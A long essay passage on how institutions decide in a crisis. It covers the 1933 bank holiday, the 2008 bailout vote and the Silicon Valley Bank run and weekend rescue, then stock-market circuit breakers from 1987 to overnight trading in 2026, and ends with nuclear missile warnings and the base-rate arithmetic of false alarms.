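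Roosevelt extended the closure, and officials began to review about 7,000 banks. Examiners usually visited each bank twice a year, and in the winter of 1933 their reports went out of date quickly. The head of the Philadelphia Reserve Bank had about 800 reports to read over the weekend. Instead, he met a leading local banker, and they listed the banks they thought were sound. In San Francisco, Governor John Calkins of the Reserve Bank opposed reopening the Bank of America, which had a million depositors. William Woodin, the Treasury Secretary, asked whether Calkins would take responsibility for keeping it shut. Calkins refused, so Woodin said the bank would open.

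On Sunday 12 March Roosevelt explained the plan on the radio to an estimated 60 million people and said that money was safer in a reopened bank than under the mattress. Banks in the twelve Reserve Bank cities opened on Monday, those in about 250 other cities on Tuesday, and others from Wednesday. People queued to put money in. The Dow Jones share index rose 15.34 per cent on 15 March, the first day of trading since the closure, and by the end of the month the public had returned two thirds of the cash it had withdrawn since early February.

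Rural America did less well. Half of the country's banks, holding about 90 per cent of bank assets, had reopened by 15 March. But 4,215 were still shut on 12 April, and many small towns had no bank for months.

### Why did it work?

Silber credits a guarantee that Roosevelt never announced. Under the Act, the Reserve Banks could supply a reopened bank with as much cash as its customers asked for. But their directors feared losses on the loans, so on 11 March Woodin sent Harrison a telegram in which Roosevelt promised to ask Congress to cover any losses. The public didn't know about the telegram, but newspapers reported that bankers believed the government now stood behind the deposits, "not officially but morally".

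To show that investors noticed, Silber tests whether the jump in share prices could have been ordinary fluctuation. Since the election, the Dow had typically moved 2.48 per cent in a day. The typical move grows with the square root of time, so over the eight trading days from 3 to 15 March it would be about 7 per cent. The actual rise, on the logarithmic scale the test uses, was 14.27 per cent, about twice as much. Chance alone would produce a move that large roughly one time in twenty. The test does not show which part of the programme investors liked, and the *Chicago Tribune* gave some of the credit to a new law that let Roosevelt cut federal salaries.

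Dighe thinks the bank reviews mattered more than Silber allows. Silber argues that only the financially naive could have believed that officials had examined thousands of banks in a week. Dighe replies that much of the public probably was naive, and that even the *Wall Street Journal* did not question the reviews. The examinations were poor. In September the head of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation told a meeting of bankers that half the banks represented in the room were insolvent, and the corporation eventually put $1.17 billion into 6,105 banks.

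The economists Peter Temin and Barrie Wigmore, whom Silber quotes, argue that the closure brought only bad news and that the recovery came when Roosevelt committed himself to inflation and a cheaper dollar. Their evidence is that share prices moved with the value of the dollar throughout 1933. Silber answers that they overlooked the jump in share prices on 15 March. Devaluation may well explain why shares kept rising until July, but it hardly explains why people queued on 13 March to deposit paper money. Wigmore's separate point about gold is stronger. The Federal Reserve threatened to publish the names of gold hoarders, Roosevelt then banned gold withdrawals, and more than half of the money that returned in March was gold.

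The pause alone cannot explain why the national bank holiday worked, because Michigan had closed its banks too. Closing banks nationwide avoided the runs on other states' banks that Michigan's closure had caused, but mainly it gave officials a week to arrange the other measures.

Silber's and Dighe's explanations are also more compatible than they seem, because the review, however crude, decided which banks would get the guarantee. Francis Awalt, the acting regulator of national banks, later explained that officials inside the Treasury expected a Reserve Bank to have to back a bank completely once it had agreed that the bank could reopen. The New York Reserve Bank's directors saw this too, and asked that no bank they were responsible for open without their approval.

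In June 1933 Congress created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which began insuring each depositor for up to $2,500 the following January. Small savers no longer had reason to run, but large depositors still did.

### Voting with the markets open

Congress voted in 1933 while the banks and the stock exchange were shut, but in September 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, it had to decide with the markets open. The Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, asked Congress for power to buy up to $700 billion of troubled mortgage assets. His first draft of the bill ran to about three pages and would have barred courts from reviewing his decisions. On 29 September the House of Representatives rejected a longer version by 228 votes to 205. Share prices dropped as the votes came in, and the Dow closed down about 7 per cent.

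Two days later the Senate passed an amended bill that, among other changes, raised the deposit insurance limit from $100,000 to $250,000. The House approved it on 3 October by 263 to 171. The fall in share prices had shown members how investors viewed a rejection, but it was not evidence that the plan would work. The Dow fell a further 18 per cent in the week after the bill became law, and within two weeks Paulson announced that he would use $250 billion of the money to buy shares in banks. As in 1933, lawmakers had acted in a hurry, and the law they passed mostly gave the Treasury discretion.

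### A quarter of the deposits in one day

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and the investors who fund them. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021. SVB put much of the new money into long-term government-backed bonds while interest rates were low, and the market value of those bonds fell when rates rose in 2022. A bank that intends to hold such bonds until they mature can leave these losses out of its capital, the cushion that protects depositors.

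The Federal Reserve supervised SVB. According to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), SVB had $15.2 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it held at the end of 2022, against reported capital of $15.5 billion. About 94 per cent of the bank's deposits exceeded the insurance limit.

On Wednesday 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2 billion from investors. Silvergate, another troubled bank, said the same day that it would close. People who spoke to the inspector general's staff thought SVB should have raised the new capital before announcing it. SVB's customers began to speculate on social media about whether the bank was solvent, and on Thursday they withdrew $42 billion.

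By early Friday the bank expected to lose another $100 billion that day. Together with Thursday's withdrawals, that came to 81 per cent of the deposits SVB had held at the end of 2022, as Banking Dive calculates from testimony to the Senate. California's bank regulator closed SVB that Friday and handed it to the FDIC. SVB's customers had moved a quarter of its deposits from their desks in a day, whereas in 1933 the whole country took four weeks to increase its holdings of cash by about a third.

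### The weekend decision

Since 1991, US law has required the FDIC to wind up a failed bank in whatever way costs its insurance fund least, and has barred it from protecting uninsured depositors if that raises the cost. The law makes an exception when the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. The exception applies only if at least two thirds of the FDIC's board and two thirds of the Federal Reserve's board recommend it in writing, and the Treasury Secretary agrees after consulting the president.

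According to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, the whole process took about two days (GAO 2023). On Thursday evening the Federal Reserve warned the FDIC that SVB might fail. On Friday the FDIC moved the insured deposits to a temporary bank and listed possible buyers, and on Saturday staff began work on the systemic risk exception.

By Sunday the FDIC had one valid bid for Silicon Valley Bank, which did not pass the cost test. Two other bids were invalid because the bidders' boards had not had time to approve them. New York's regulator closed a second bank, Signature, the same day. The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve voted unanimously for an exception to the cost test, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approved it after consulting President Joe Biden. That evening the authorities announced that they would protect every deposit at both banks, and customers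 could withdraw their money on Monday.

The officials mainly argued that the run would spread. Signature was already failing, and other regional banks were losing deposits. Many of SVB's uninsured depositors were employers. Some could not pay their staff that Friday, and a few sold their claims on the bank for 90 cents on the dollar to get cash. Federal Reserve staff admitted that they did not know how much the insurance fund would lose. The FDIC later put the loss from SVB at about $16.1 billion, which by law it must recover from the banking industry.

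The Federal Reserve also set up an emergency lending programme the same weekend. Banks could borrow for up to a year against the face value of government-backed bonds, even if the market price was lower. In the invented example, the bank could then borrow 95 against bonds that would sell for only 76 in a hurry and pay everyone who asked, so depositors would never reach the point where it is better to run. Banks had borrowed $79 billion by early April.

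GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) concludes that the FDIC's actions probably helped. Withdrawals from banks outside the 25 largest slowed in the following week and stabilised the week after. Nobody can know how those banks would have fared otherwise, or how much of the improvement came from the lending programme. The rescue could also do harm later if depositors and bankers come to expect another one and take less care.

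The officials could move this quickly because Congress had decided the main questions in 1991, including who had to vote, what they had to find and who would pay. They were also lucky that the run came just before a weekend, when banks close, which gave them a short bank holiday that no one had to declare. If the run had started on a Monday, they would have had to work with other banks open and their customers watching.

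### Two years of warnings

Supervisors had much longer than a weekend to act on SVB's problems. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review of their work. On publishing it in April, the Federal Reserve (2023) said that SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, triple the average for similar banks.

Examiners issued six warnings about SVB's management of liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals, on 2 November 2021, sixteen months before the run, but kept rating its liquidity as satisfactory. They first downgraded the bank's overall rating in August 2022, after an assessment that had begun in September 2021. In November 2022 they sent a warning about its interest-rate modelling and decided to lower another rating. They planned to tell SVB formally about the lower rating early in 2023, but the bank failed before they did. In February 2023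 staff told the Federal Reserve's governors that SVB's unrealised losses had reached 110 per cent of its capital by the previous autumn.

The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, by Barr's team, calls the supervision of SVB "too deliberative", with too much time spent gathering evidence and seeking consensus. The review blames a 2018 law and the rules that followed, which eased standards for banks of SVB's size, and a change in culture under Barr's predecessor. Staff told reviewers that they had felt pressure to meet a higher burden of proof before acting. They also described a "cliff effect" in 2021, when SVB's assets passed $100 billion and a new team had to take over. Nobody had prepared the handover, partly because senior officials did not want examiners to apply the stricter standards early.

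The inspector general gives a different account of the causes. Examiners spent 7,919 hours on SVB in 2019 and 6,872 in 2020, although its assets grew from almost $70 billion to over $100 billion. Under a planning model designed for small local banks, the recommended time for liquidity was 50 hours a year. The large-bank team had far more time, 24,719 hours in 2022, but concentrated on whether the bank had proper risk-management processes. In August 2022 the team still described SVB's large holdings of cash and government-backed bonds as a source of safety.

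Davis Polk's *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023), a law firm's note to its clients, stresses that the inspector general did not blame the change in culture and found that the 2018 law had an effect only while SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion of assets. The firm trusts the inspector general's account more because its writers were independent of the supervisors and had more time. Davis Polk's clients include banks, which would gain if regulators took that view. But Barr's team acknowledges in the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) that it worked with hindsight and in under seven weeks, and that a longer study might reach other conclusions.

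The House Oversight Committee (2023) published testimony from a witness who went further, arguing that supervisors had been assertive enough, but about the wrong risks. The list of 31 open warnings partly supports this. Six concern liquidity and one concerns interest rates, while many of the others concern matters such as passwords, data and vendors. If poor focus was the problem, a faster procedure would have produced more warnings about the wrong risks. But the six liquidity warnings were about the right danger and came in plenty of time, and examiners did not follow them up with anything stronger, which fits Barr's diagnosis better.

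The delay also made the eventual remedy dangerous. Barr told senators that SVB's overdue attempt to repair its finances set off the run. In 2021 the bank could have raised capital without causing alarm, but officials did not know how long that option would last. By March 2023, depositors took any visible repair as a sign of trouble.

### Preparing for faster runs

Another part of the 1991 legislation already required regulators to step in when a bank's capital fell below set levels. GAO warned in 2011 that a bank's problems show up late in its capital, and recommended adding triggers tied to specific unsafe practices. Regulators raised the capital levels in 2013 but did not add those triggers. The existing triggers were of little use for a bank whose largest losses did not count against its capital.

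The main liquidity rule for the largest banks is also designed for slower events, since it requires them to hold enough cash and easily sold assets for 30 days of stress. Insurance Journal's *Fed Plans Broad Revamp of Bank Oversight After SVB Failure* (2023) reported that Barr promised to re-examine the liquidity rules, beginning with uninsured deposits. In July 2023 federal regulators advised banks to arrange and test their emergency borrowing in advance, which SVB had lacked a workable plan to do.

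In January 2024 Michael Hsu, the acting head of the agency that oversees national banks, suggested a new test of whether banks could meet heavy withdrawals for five days, partly by borrowing against assets already pledged to the Federal Reserve. Barr outlined a similar requirement that May, linked to a bank's uninsured deposits. Pledging the assets beforehand matters because a central bank has to value them before it can lend, and a bank losing $42 billion in a day does not have time to wait.

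Another approach is to give large depositors less reason to run. In a May 2023 paper on deposit insurance, the FDIC favoured much higher cover for the accounts businesses use to pay wages and suppliers. In September 2025 two senators, Bill Hagerty and Angela Alsobrooks, proposed insuring such accounts up to $10 million, except at the very largest banks. Higher cover would work however fast a run moved, because it removes the motive for running, but it also gives companies less reason to check whether their bank is sound.

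Regulators could also try to slow withdrawals directly, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices plunge. This is harder with banks, because customers who know their bank may freeze withdrawals have a reason to take their money out first. Michigan's closure drained banks in other states this way.

Federal Reserve supervision has since moved closer to what critics of Barr's review wanted. Michelle Bowman succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision in 2025, and late that year the Fed told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less effort on procedures and paperwork. The new instructions address the complaint about passwords and vendors, but they set no deadline for examiners to act when a bank leaves a serious warning unresolved.

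## Automatic trading halts on stock exchanges

Stock exchanges have little time to deliberate in a crash, so they decide beforehand when to stop trading. If share prices fall by a set amount, computers halt trading across the whole market. Traders call this a *circuit breaker*. The price fall triggers the halt without anyone having to decide, and the halt is a holding measure that in most cases ends after a few minutes. Federal Reserve examiners had much more time with Silicon Valley Bank, which they warned about its liquidity sixteen months before it failed, but no rule told them when to do more.

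### How a halt works

American exchanges compare the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies' shares, with its level at the previous close. If it closed at 5,000 yesterday, the rules for today are these:

| Fall in the index | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4,650 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 4,350 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
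| 20% | 4,000 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The late exemption lets the market close in an orderly way at 4 p.m. Earlier in the day, a fall in the index to 4,650 stops trading for 15 minutes, and the exchanges then reopen each share with an auction. If prices keep falling, the next halt comes when the index reaches 4,350.

A halt stops trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 series of options, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of a share. Exchange staff open a conference call with regulators when a halt looks likely, but nobody on the call votes on whether to halt trading.

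A single share can crash while the index hardly moves, so the exchanges also prevent trades outside each share's *price band*, a range around its recent price. If a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists it must pause trading in it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, approved this arrangement and explains that the bands stop sudden swings while the pauses make room for "more fundamental price moves" (SEC, 2024). A mistyped order can't trade outside the band, but a share whose value has really changed can reopen at a new price after the pause.

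### Choosing the numbers

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6 per cent, still its largest one-day percentage fall. The following January, a presidential task force under the banker Nicholas Brady traced much of the fall to a few large institutions that sold mechanically, whatever the price. Many used *portfolio insurance*, a strategy of selling futures on a share index as the market dropped. (A *future* is a contract to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now.) The task force recommended circuit breakers that would cover shares, options and futures together. A pause would give firms time to settle debts and check that their trading partners were solvent, and would let potential buyers see how many sellers were waiting. It also insisted that the mechanism be in place before a crisis, unlike the bank holidays of 1933, which officials had improvised.

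The SEC approved the first rules for automatic halts in October 1988. Trading would stop for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400. According to SEC (2022), those falls equalled 12 and 19 per cent of the index at the time. But share prices rose, and by July 1996 a fall of 250 points was only 4.5 per cent. Regulators shortened the halts that month, and early in 1997 they raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points.

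The circuit breaker tripped for the first time on 27 October 1997, after a fall of 4.5 per cent. Trading resumed half an hour later, and the market soon hit the second trigger, at about 7 per cent. The industry concluded that neither fall had justified a halt. Nobody had chosen to make the triggers so sensitive. They were set in points, so as prices rose year by year, a smaller percentage fall was enough to reach them. The computation threshold in AI law has instead become looser, as developers found ways to improve models without crossing it.

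In 1998 the exchanges switched to halting trading after falls of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, so that rising share prices would no longer make halts easier to trigger. In the next emergency, the thresholds proved too high and the system too slow.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an event known as the *flash crash*. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed it second by second. The CFTC's *STAFF REPORT ON MAY 6, 2010 MARKET EVENTS* records that they released their findings on 30 September, and MarketWatch published an edited summary, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

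Worries about Greek debt had already pushed prices down that day, and buyers were scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (electronically traded futures on the S&P 500) worth about $4.1 billion. The company used an algorithm set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the same company had combined human traders with several algorithms and needed more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts.

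High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand at once, and from 2:41 they sold aggressively to get rid of theirs. Their selling added to the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. The price fell 3 per cent in four minutes. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, mostly among themselves, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their morning level, and the price fell another 1.7 per cent in those seconds.

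At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to climb.

The market-wide circuit breaker did not trip because the market fell about 9 per cent, short of the first trigger. Even a 10 per cent fall would not have stopped trading, because under the 1998 rules that trigger did not apply after 2:30 p.m.

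CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, said that its pause had ultimately led to the rally. The timing supports this, and the regulators' staff found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the five seconds. But the big seller's algorithm, which had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, kept selling until 2:51, so the market absorbed more than half of the order while prices were rising. Buyers had been missing, and five seconds was evidently long enough for other firms' computers to place orders. Some of those buyers might have come back anyway once the price was so low, and we cannot tell how many from a single crash.

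The pause also did little for individual shares, whose worst moments came after it. Many trading firms had their own automatic pauses, which let staff check the data and the firm's risks after a sudden price move. Each pause was prudent for the firm, but so many firms paused at once that some shares had no real buyers left. Orders to sell were then filled at *stub quotes*, placeholder offers that firms post at prices far from the market because they must always quote something. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. investors made over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from where they had been, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the close. A halt that covers everyone gives all traders the same time to think, but when firms pause separately, the others have to trade without them.

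An advisory committee to the two regulators agreed that the five-second pause had worked. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, it warned that five seconds could be too short after major news. Computers can reset their orders in seconds, but people need minutes or longer to find out what has happened.

The SEC first responded with a five-minute trading pause for any large company's share that moved 10 per cent within five minutes, and later with the price bands. In 2012 it lowered the market-wide triggers to the present 7, 13 and 20 per cent, shortened the halts to 15 minutes and had the exchanges recalculate the trigger levels daily.

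### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

These halts respond to prices, so they may do nothing about a firm whose software is bankrupting it. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American broker, began trading with new code in the program that divided its customers' orders and sent them to exchanges. While handling 212 small orders from retail customers, the program sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes and made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*. Knight lost more than $460 million and came close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

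A technician had failed to copy the new code to one of the servers, and no colleague checked. The old code still on that server was supposed to stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's request. But Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that Knight had earlier moved the feature that counted completed trades and had never retested the old code, so the server kept buying and selling without limit.

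Knight's computers had emailed staff dozens of error messages, according to the International Business Times' *Knight Capital Fined for $460m NYSE Trading Glitch*. The SEC found that Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The firm had no written procedure for such an emergency, so its engineers looked for the fault while the orders kept going out. At one point they removed the new code from the servers where it was working, which made those servers run the faulty old code as well. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders.

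Knight's staff were on the loop in the sense that they could have shut the system down at any time. They tried to understand the problem first, which makes sense when an error costs little. But this error was costing $10 million a minute, so they should have shut the system down before investigating.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement of the 2010 market access rule. According to *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a note by the law firm WilmerHale, the rule requires brokers to install controls against mistaken orders, duplicate orders and orders that exceed pre-set capital limits. A working control of that kind would have stopped Knight's server as soon as it reached the limit, even if nobody had read the emails.

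### When the halt itself speeds up selling

When investors know the index level at which trading will halt, they have a reason to trade before the market reaches it. Someone who wants to sell today may hurry if the index is at 4,680 and trading will stop at 4,650. Economists call the resulting rush the *magnet effect*. It resembles a run on a bank that depositors expect to freeze withdrawals.

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed in theory how halts could increase price swings by making people trade earlier. When he modeled a halt covering both a main market and a smaller one, traders moved to the smaller market as the trigger approached, and prices there became more volatile.

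*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) develops a fuller model in which no one needs to panic. Investors who are more optimistic about a company's future borrow from pessimists to buy more shares. This is fairly safe while the market is open, because optimists can sell a little whenever the price drops. During a halt they can't sell, and a fall in the shares' value could leave them unable to repay, so they have to pay off their loans before trading stops. To do that, they must sell shares to the pessimists, who will buy only at a price that looks right to them.

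Suppose, with invented numbers, that optimists think the index is worth 4,900, pessimists think it is worth 4,500, and both groups are equally rich. Without a circuit breaker, the price settles near 4,700. If trading halts at 4,650, optimists know that a small further fall would trap them, so they start to sell. Their selling pushes the price towards 4,500, triggering a halt that happens only because investors prepared for one.

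The model predicts that as the trigger gets closer, prices swing more, large falls become more likely than large rises, and trading jumps. Chen and colleagues report that market data support these predictions, but they do not conclude that exchanges should abolish halts. Circuit breakers can leave investors as a whole better or worse off, depending on how much they trade to share risks and how much to speculate on mistaken beliefs. A halt in the model lasts for the rest of the trading period, so the results apply more directly to a closure for the day than to a 15-minute break.

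### China's week, and America's in March 2020

China tested a strict version of the rule in January 2016. A 5 per cent fall in its main index of large shares stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. Both triggers tripped on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again on 7 January, when the market was open for only about a quarter of an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Wang, Kim and colleagues studied both days in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* and judged the halts a failure.

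China's rule paused trading when the index fell 5% and closed the market for the day when it fell 7%, the level that triggers the first pause in the United States. After the Chinese pause, a further fall of only two percentage points would stop everyone from trading until the next day, so nervous investors had good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. The American rule leaves 13 percentage points between the first pause and closure. Chinese prices might have fallen as far without the rule, because investors were worried about the economy and the currency, but the speed of the second fall on 7 January is what the magnet effect would produce.

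In the United States, an advisory subcommittee cited the Chinese experience in 2016 and recommended raising the first trigger from 7 to 10 per cent, but the exchanges kept it at 7. As Covid-19 spread in March 2020, the S&P 500 hit the 7 per cent trigger on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, causing the first market-wide halts since 1997.

A working group of exchanges and industry advisers concluded that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market. It found no magnet effect, in which prices fall faster as they near a halt threshold. On 11 March the index fell by 6.07 per cent, short of the 7 per cent that triggers the first halt. After the halt on 16 March its loss reached 12.18 per cent, short of the second threshold at 13 per cent. On the other three days with halts, the index reached lows of between 8 and 10 per cent, which the group took as a sign that prices were settling without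 being drawn to the next threshold.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because two days on which prices stopped near a trigger cannot rule out that the trigger made prices approach it faster. The halts on the 9th, 12th and 16th also came at or soon after the opening, on the 16th after one second, so there was very little price movement before them to study.

The SEC found the evidence inconclusive on whether the halts had reduced volatility. Three of the halts followed almost no trading, so nobody could compare price swings before and after them. Prices usually swing most at the start of the day and settle later, with or without a halt, and some stocks became more volatile after reopening. The SEC was more confident that the halts had done no harm, because shares reopened normally and the opening and reopening auctions together were about as large as ordinary opening auctions in January.

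The SEC made the rules permanent on that basis in March 2022, with conditions meant to keep the triggers up to date. The exchanges must test the system, report their analysis of any halt within six months and review the rules whenever the market falls by more than 5 per cent. In the 1990s officials reconsidered the trigger levels only after those levels had become plainly wrong.

### Ten halts in Seoul and trading through the night

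South Korea's exchange stops trading for 20 minutes when its main index, the KOSPI, falls by 8 per cent. This happened at least ten times in 2026. The fifth halt came on 26 June, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), and the eighth on 29 July, according to a report under the same headline. The tenth came on 6 November, three minutes after the market opened, according to the newspaper's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). Investors were selling technology shares because they feared that the Democrats' victory in the American midterm elections would slow the building of AI data centres. Heavy selling of technology shares also set off the halts of 26 June and 29 July, but the one on 13 July followed fresh strikes between the United States and Iran, according to the newspaper's report that day.

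A halt threshold set as a percentage does not become outdated when the index rises, unlike one set in points, but it can still become too sensitive if prices swing more than they used to. The S&P 500 had fallen by 7 per cent or more during a trading day only 16 times between 1962 and the working group's study. If 8 per cent falls keep recurring in Seoul, the exchange will have to decide whether they still justify a pause. Repeated halts may lead investors to stay calm or to sell earlier next time, and a count of ten halts does not show which.

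ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reported that Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange's Arca platform and others planned to stay open 23 hours a day, five days a week, from 9 p.m. on Sunday 6 December 2026. Overnight trades through brokers and banks made up only 0.8 per cent of the total in the second quarter of that year. With so few buyers and sellers, a modest order can move a price a long way. The 7 and 13 per cent halts operate only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m., so they would not apply overnight.

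The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved temporary price bands for trading between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. Each share has two reference prices, its official close and its last standard-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. The band runs from 20 per cent below the lower price to 20 per cent above the higher one. If a share closes at $100 and slips to $90 by 7:45, it can trade overnight between $72 and $120. The bands end at 4 a.m. because many companies publish their results before the market's regular opening, and prices must be able to adjust.

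Trading in a share does not pause automatically when its price reaches the edge of its overnight band. The exchange that lists the share may halt trading if the band is keeping the market from finding its price, and the halt then lasts until the overnight session ends. This leaves a person to make a decision that a 15-second rule makes during the day. The exchanges had some reason for caution. MEMX's *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (2025), a poll of the exchange's own members, found 74 per cent in favour of extending price bands to all trading hours, but MEMX doubted whether halts were needed or useful where a band rests on a fixed reference price.

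Futures on the S&P 500 follow tighter rules overnight. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a hard limit of 7 per cent either way, and a two-minute pause after any move of more than 3.5 per cent within an hour. If bad news arrives at 2 a.m., the futures may reach their limit while the underlying shares can fall much further. Investors who can no longer sell futures could turn to the thinly traded shares, much as Subrahmanyam's traders moved to the smaller market. The exchanges plan to collect evidence on overnight trading before proposing permanent rules.

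## Missile warnings and automated air defence

An unnecessary trading halt delays investors by a few minutes, but nobody can call back a missile. Armed forces have had to make such irreversible decisions in days, minutes or seconds. The less time they have had, the more they have had to decide in advance or leave to machines.

### Days: Cuba in October 1962

On 16 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. He gathered a small group of advisers, who debated in secret for most of a week. On the first day most of them leaned towards bombing the sites, and Kennedy expected to order at least a limited strike.

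The plan looked worse as they examined it. Air Force commanders could not promise to destroy every missile, and Soviet crews might fire any that survived. A surprise attack would kill Soviet soldiers and might lead the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to move against West Berlin. Kennedy's brother Robert, the attorney general, compared it to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued for a naval blockade, and by 20 October the president had agreed. He announced it on television two days later, calling it a "quarantine" because a blockade is an act of war.

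The quarantine kept new weapons out of Cuba but did not remove the missiles already there, and work on their sites continued. It gave Kennedy and Khrushchev time to exchange letters, and Kennedy could still order an air strike if the letters failed. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret assurance about American missiles in Turkey.

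*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Robert Kennedy's later judgement that a decision within twenty-four hours would have led to a very different course, "filled with far more risks". Kennedy was not neutral, since he had argued against the surprise attack. But historians later learned that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against the invasion that American planners expected to follow an air strike.

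The week of talk also gave Soviet crews time to get their missiles ready. It was possible only because Khrushchev did not know that the Americans had found the sites. If the news had leaked, Kennedy would have had to respond in public before he had settled on a plan, much as bank regulators lose their time to confer once depositors hear about the meeting.

### Minutes: what is left for a president

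A land-based intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two American senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). A missile launched from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner and destroy radars and command posts before the land-based missiles landed.

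A president would have only a small part of the half hour to decide. Satellites must first detect the launch, and officers must then decide whether the signal is real. A declassified 1975 study (National Security Archive, 2019) estimated that American Minuteman missiles would take about seven minutes to reach high altitude after a president's decision. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes former defence secretary Robert Gates, who put the president's decision time at three to seven minutes.

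The United States therefore filtered warnings through a series of telephone conferences with increasingly senior people. In the first, a *missile display conference*, officers at the main command posts compared what their screens showed. If the commander of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles, saw a possible threat, a *threat assessment conference* brought in people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The president would join only in a *missile attack conference*.

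Hart and Goldwater counted the warning conferences between January 1979 and June 1980. Officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147, nearly two a week, about possible threats to North America. Four warnings reached the second stage, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference. One of the four came from a piece of rocket in a decaying low orbit, one from a Soviet training launch, and two from faults in the warning system.

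### What an alarm is worth

A very accurate detector can still be wrong nearly every time it sounds. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given occasion is 1 in 100,000. The detector catches 99 per cent of attacks, and it raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 of the occasions when there is no attack. Over ten million such occasions, the results would be:

| | Attack | No attack |
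|---|---|---|
| Occasions | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| The detector raises an alarm | 99 | about 10,000 |
| A second, independent detector agrees | 98 | about 10 |

Only 99 of the roughly 10,100 alarms are real, so an alarm means an attack about 1 per cent of the time. In general,

P(attack | alarm) = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the chance of an attack before the alarm, c the share of attacks the detector catches and f its false alarm rate. Attacks are so rare that even a small false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. The starting chance p is the *base rate*, and people who hear that a detector is "99 per cent accurate" easily forget it.

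If a second detector with the same accuracy also raises an alarm, 98 of the remaining 108 cases are real, or about 91 per cent. If it shows nothing, the chance of an attack falls to about 1 in 10,000. These figures hold only if the two detectors do not make the same mistakes. American designers had this in mind when they combined satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket motor, with radars, which track the missile itself.

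The base rate also depends on politics. In a crisis it might be 1 in 100, and a single alarm from the first detector would then be correct about 91 per cent of the time. Nobody can measure the base rate, so leaders have to guess it, and fear may push their guess up when a mistake would be most dangerous.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a mass Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers checked the raw satellite data and contacted the radar stations, and neither showed any missiles. The alarm lasted six minutes, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*.

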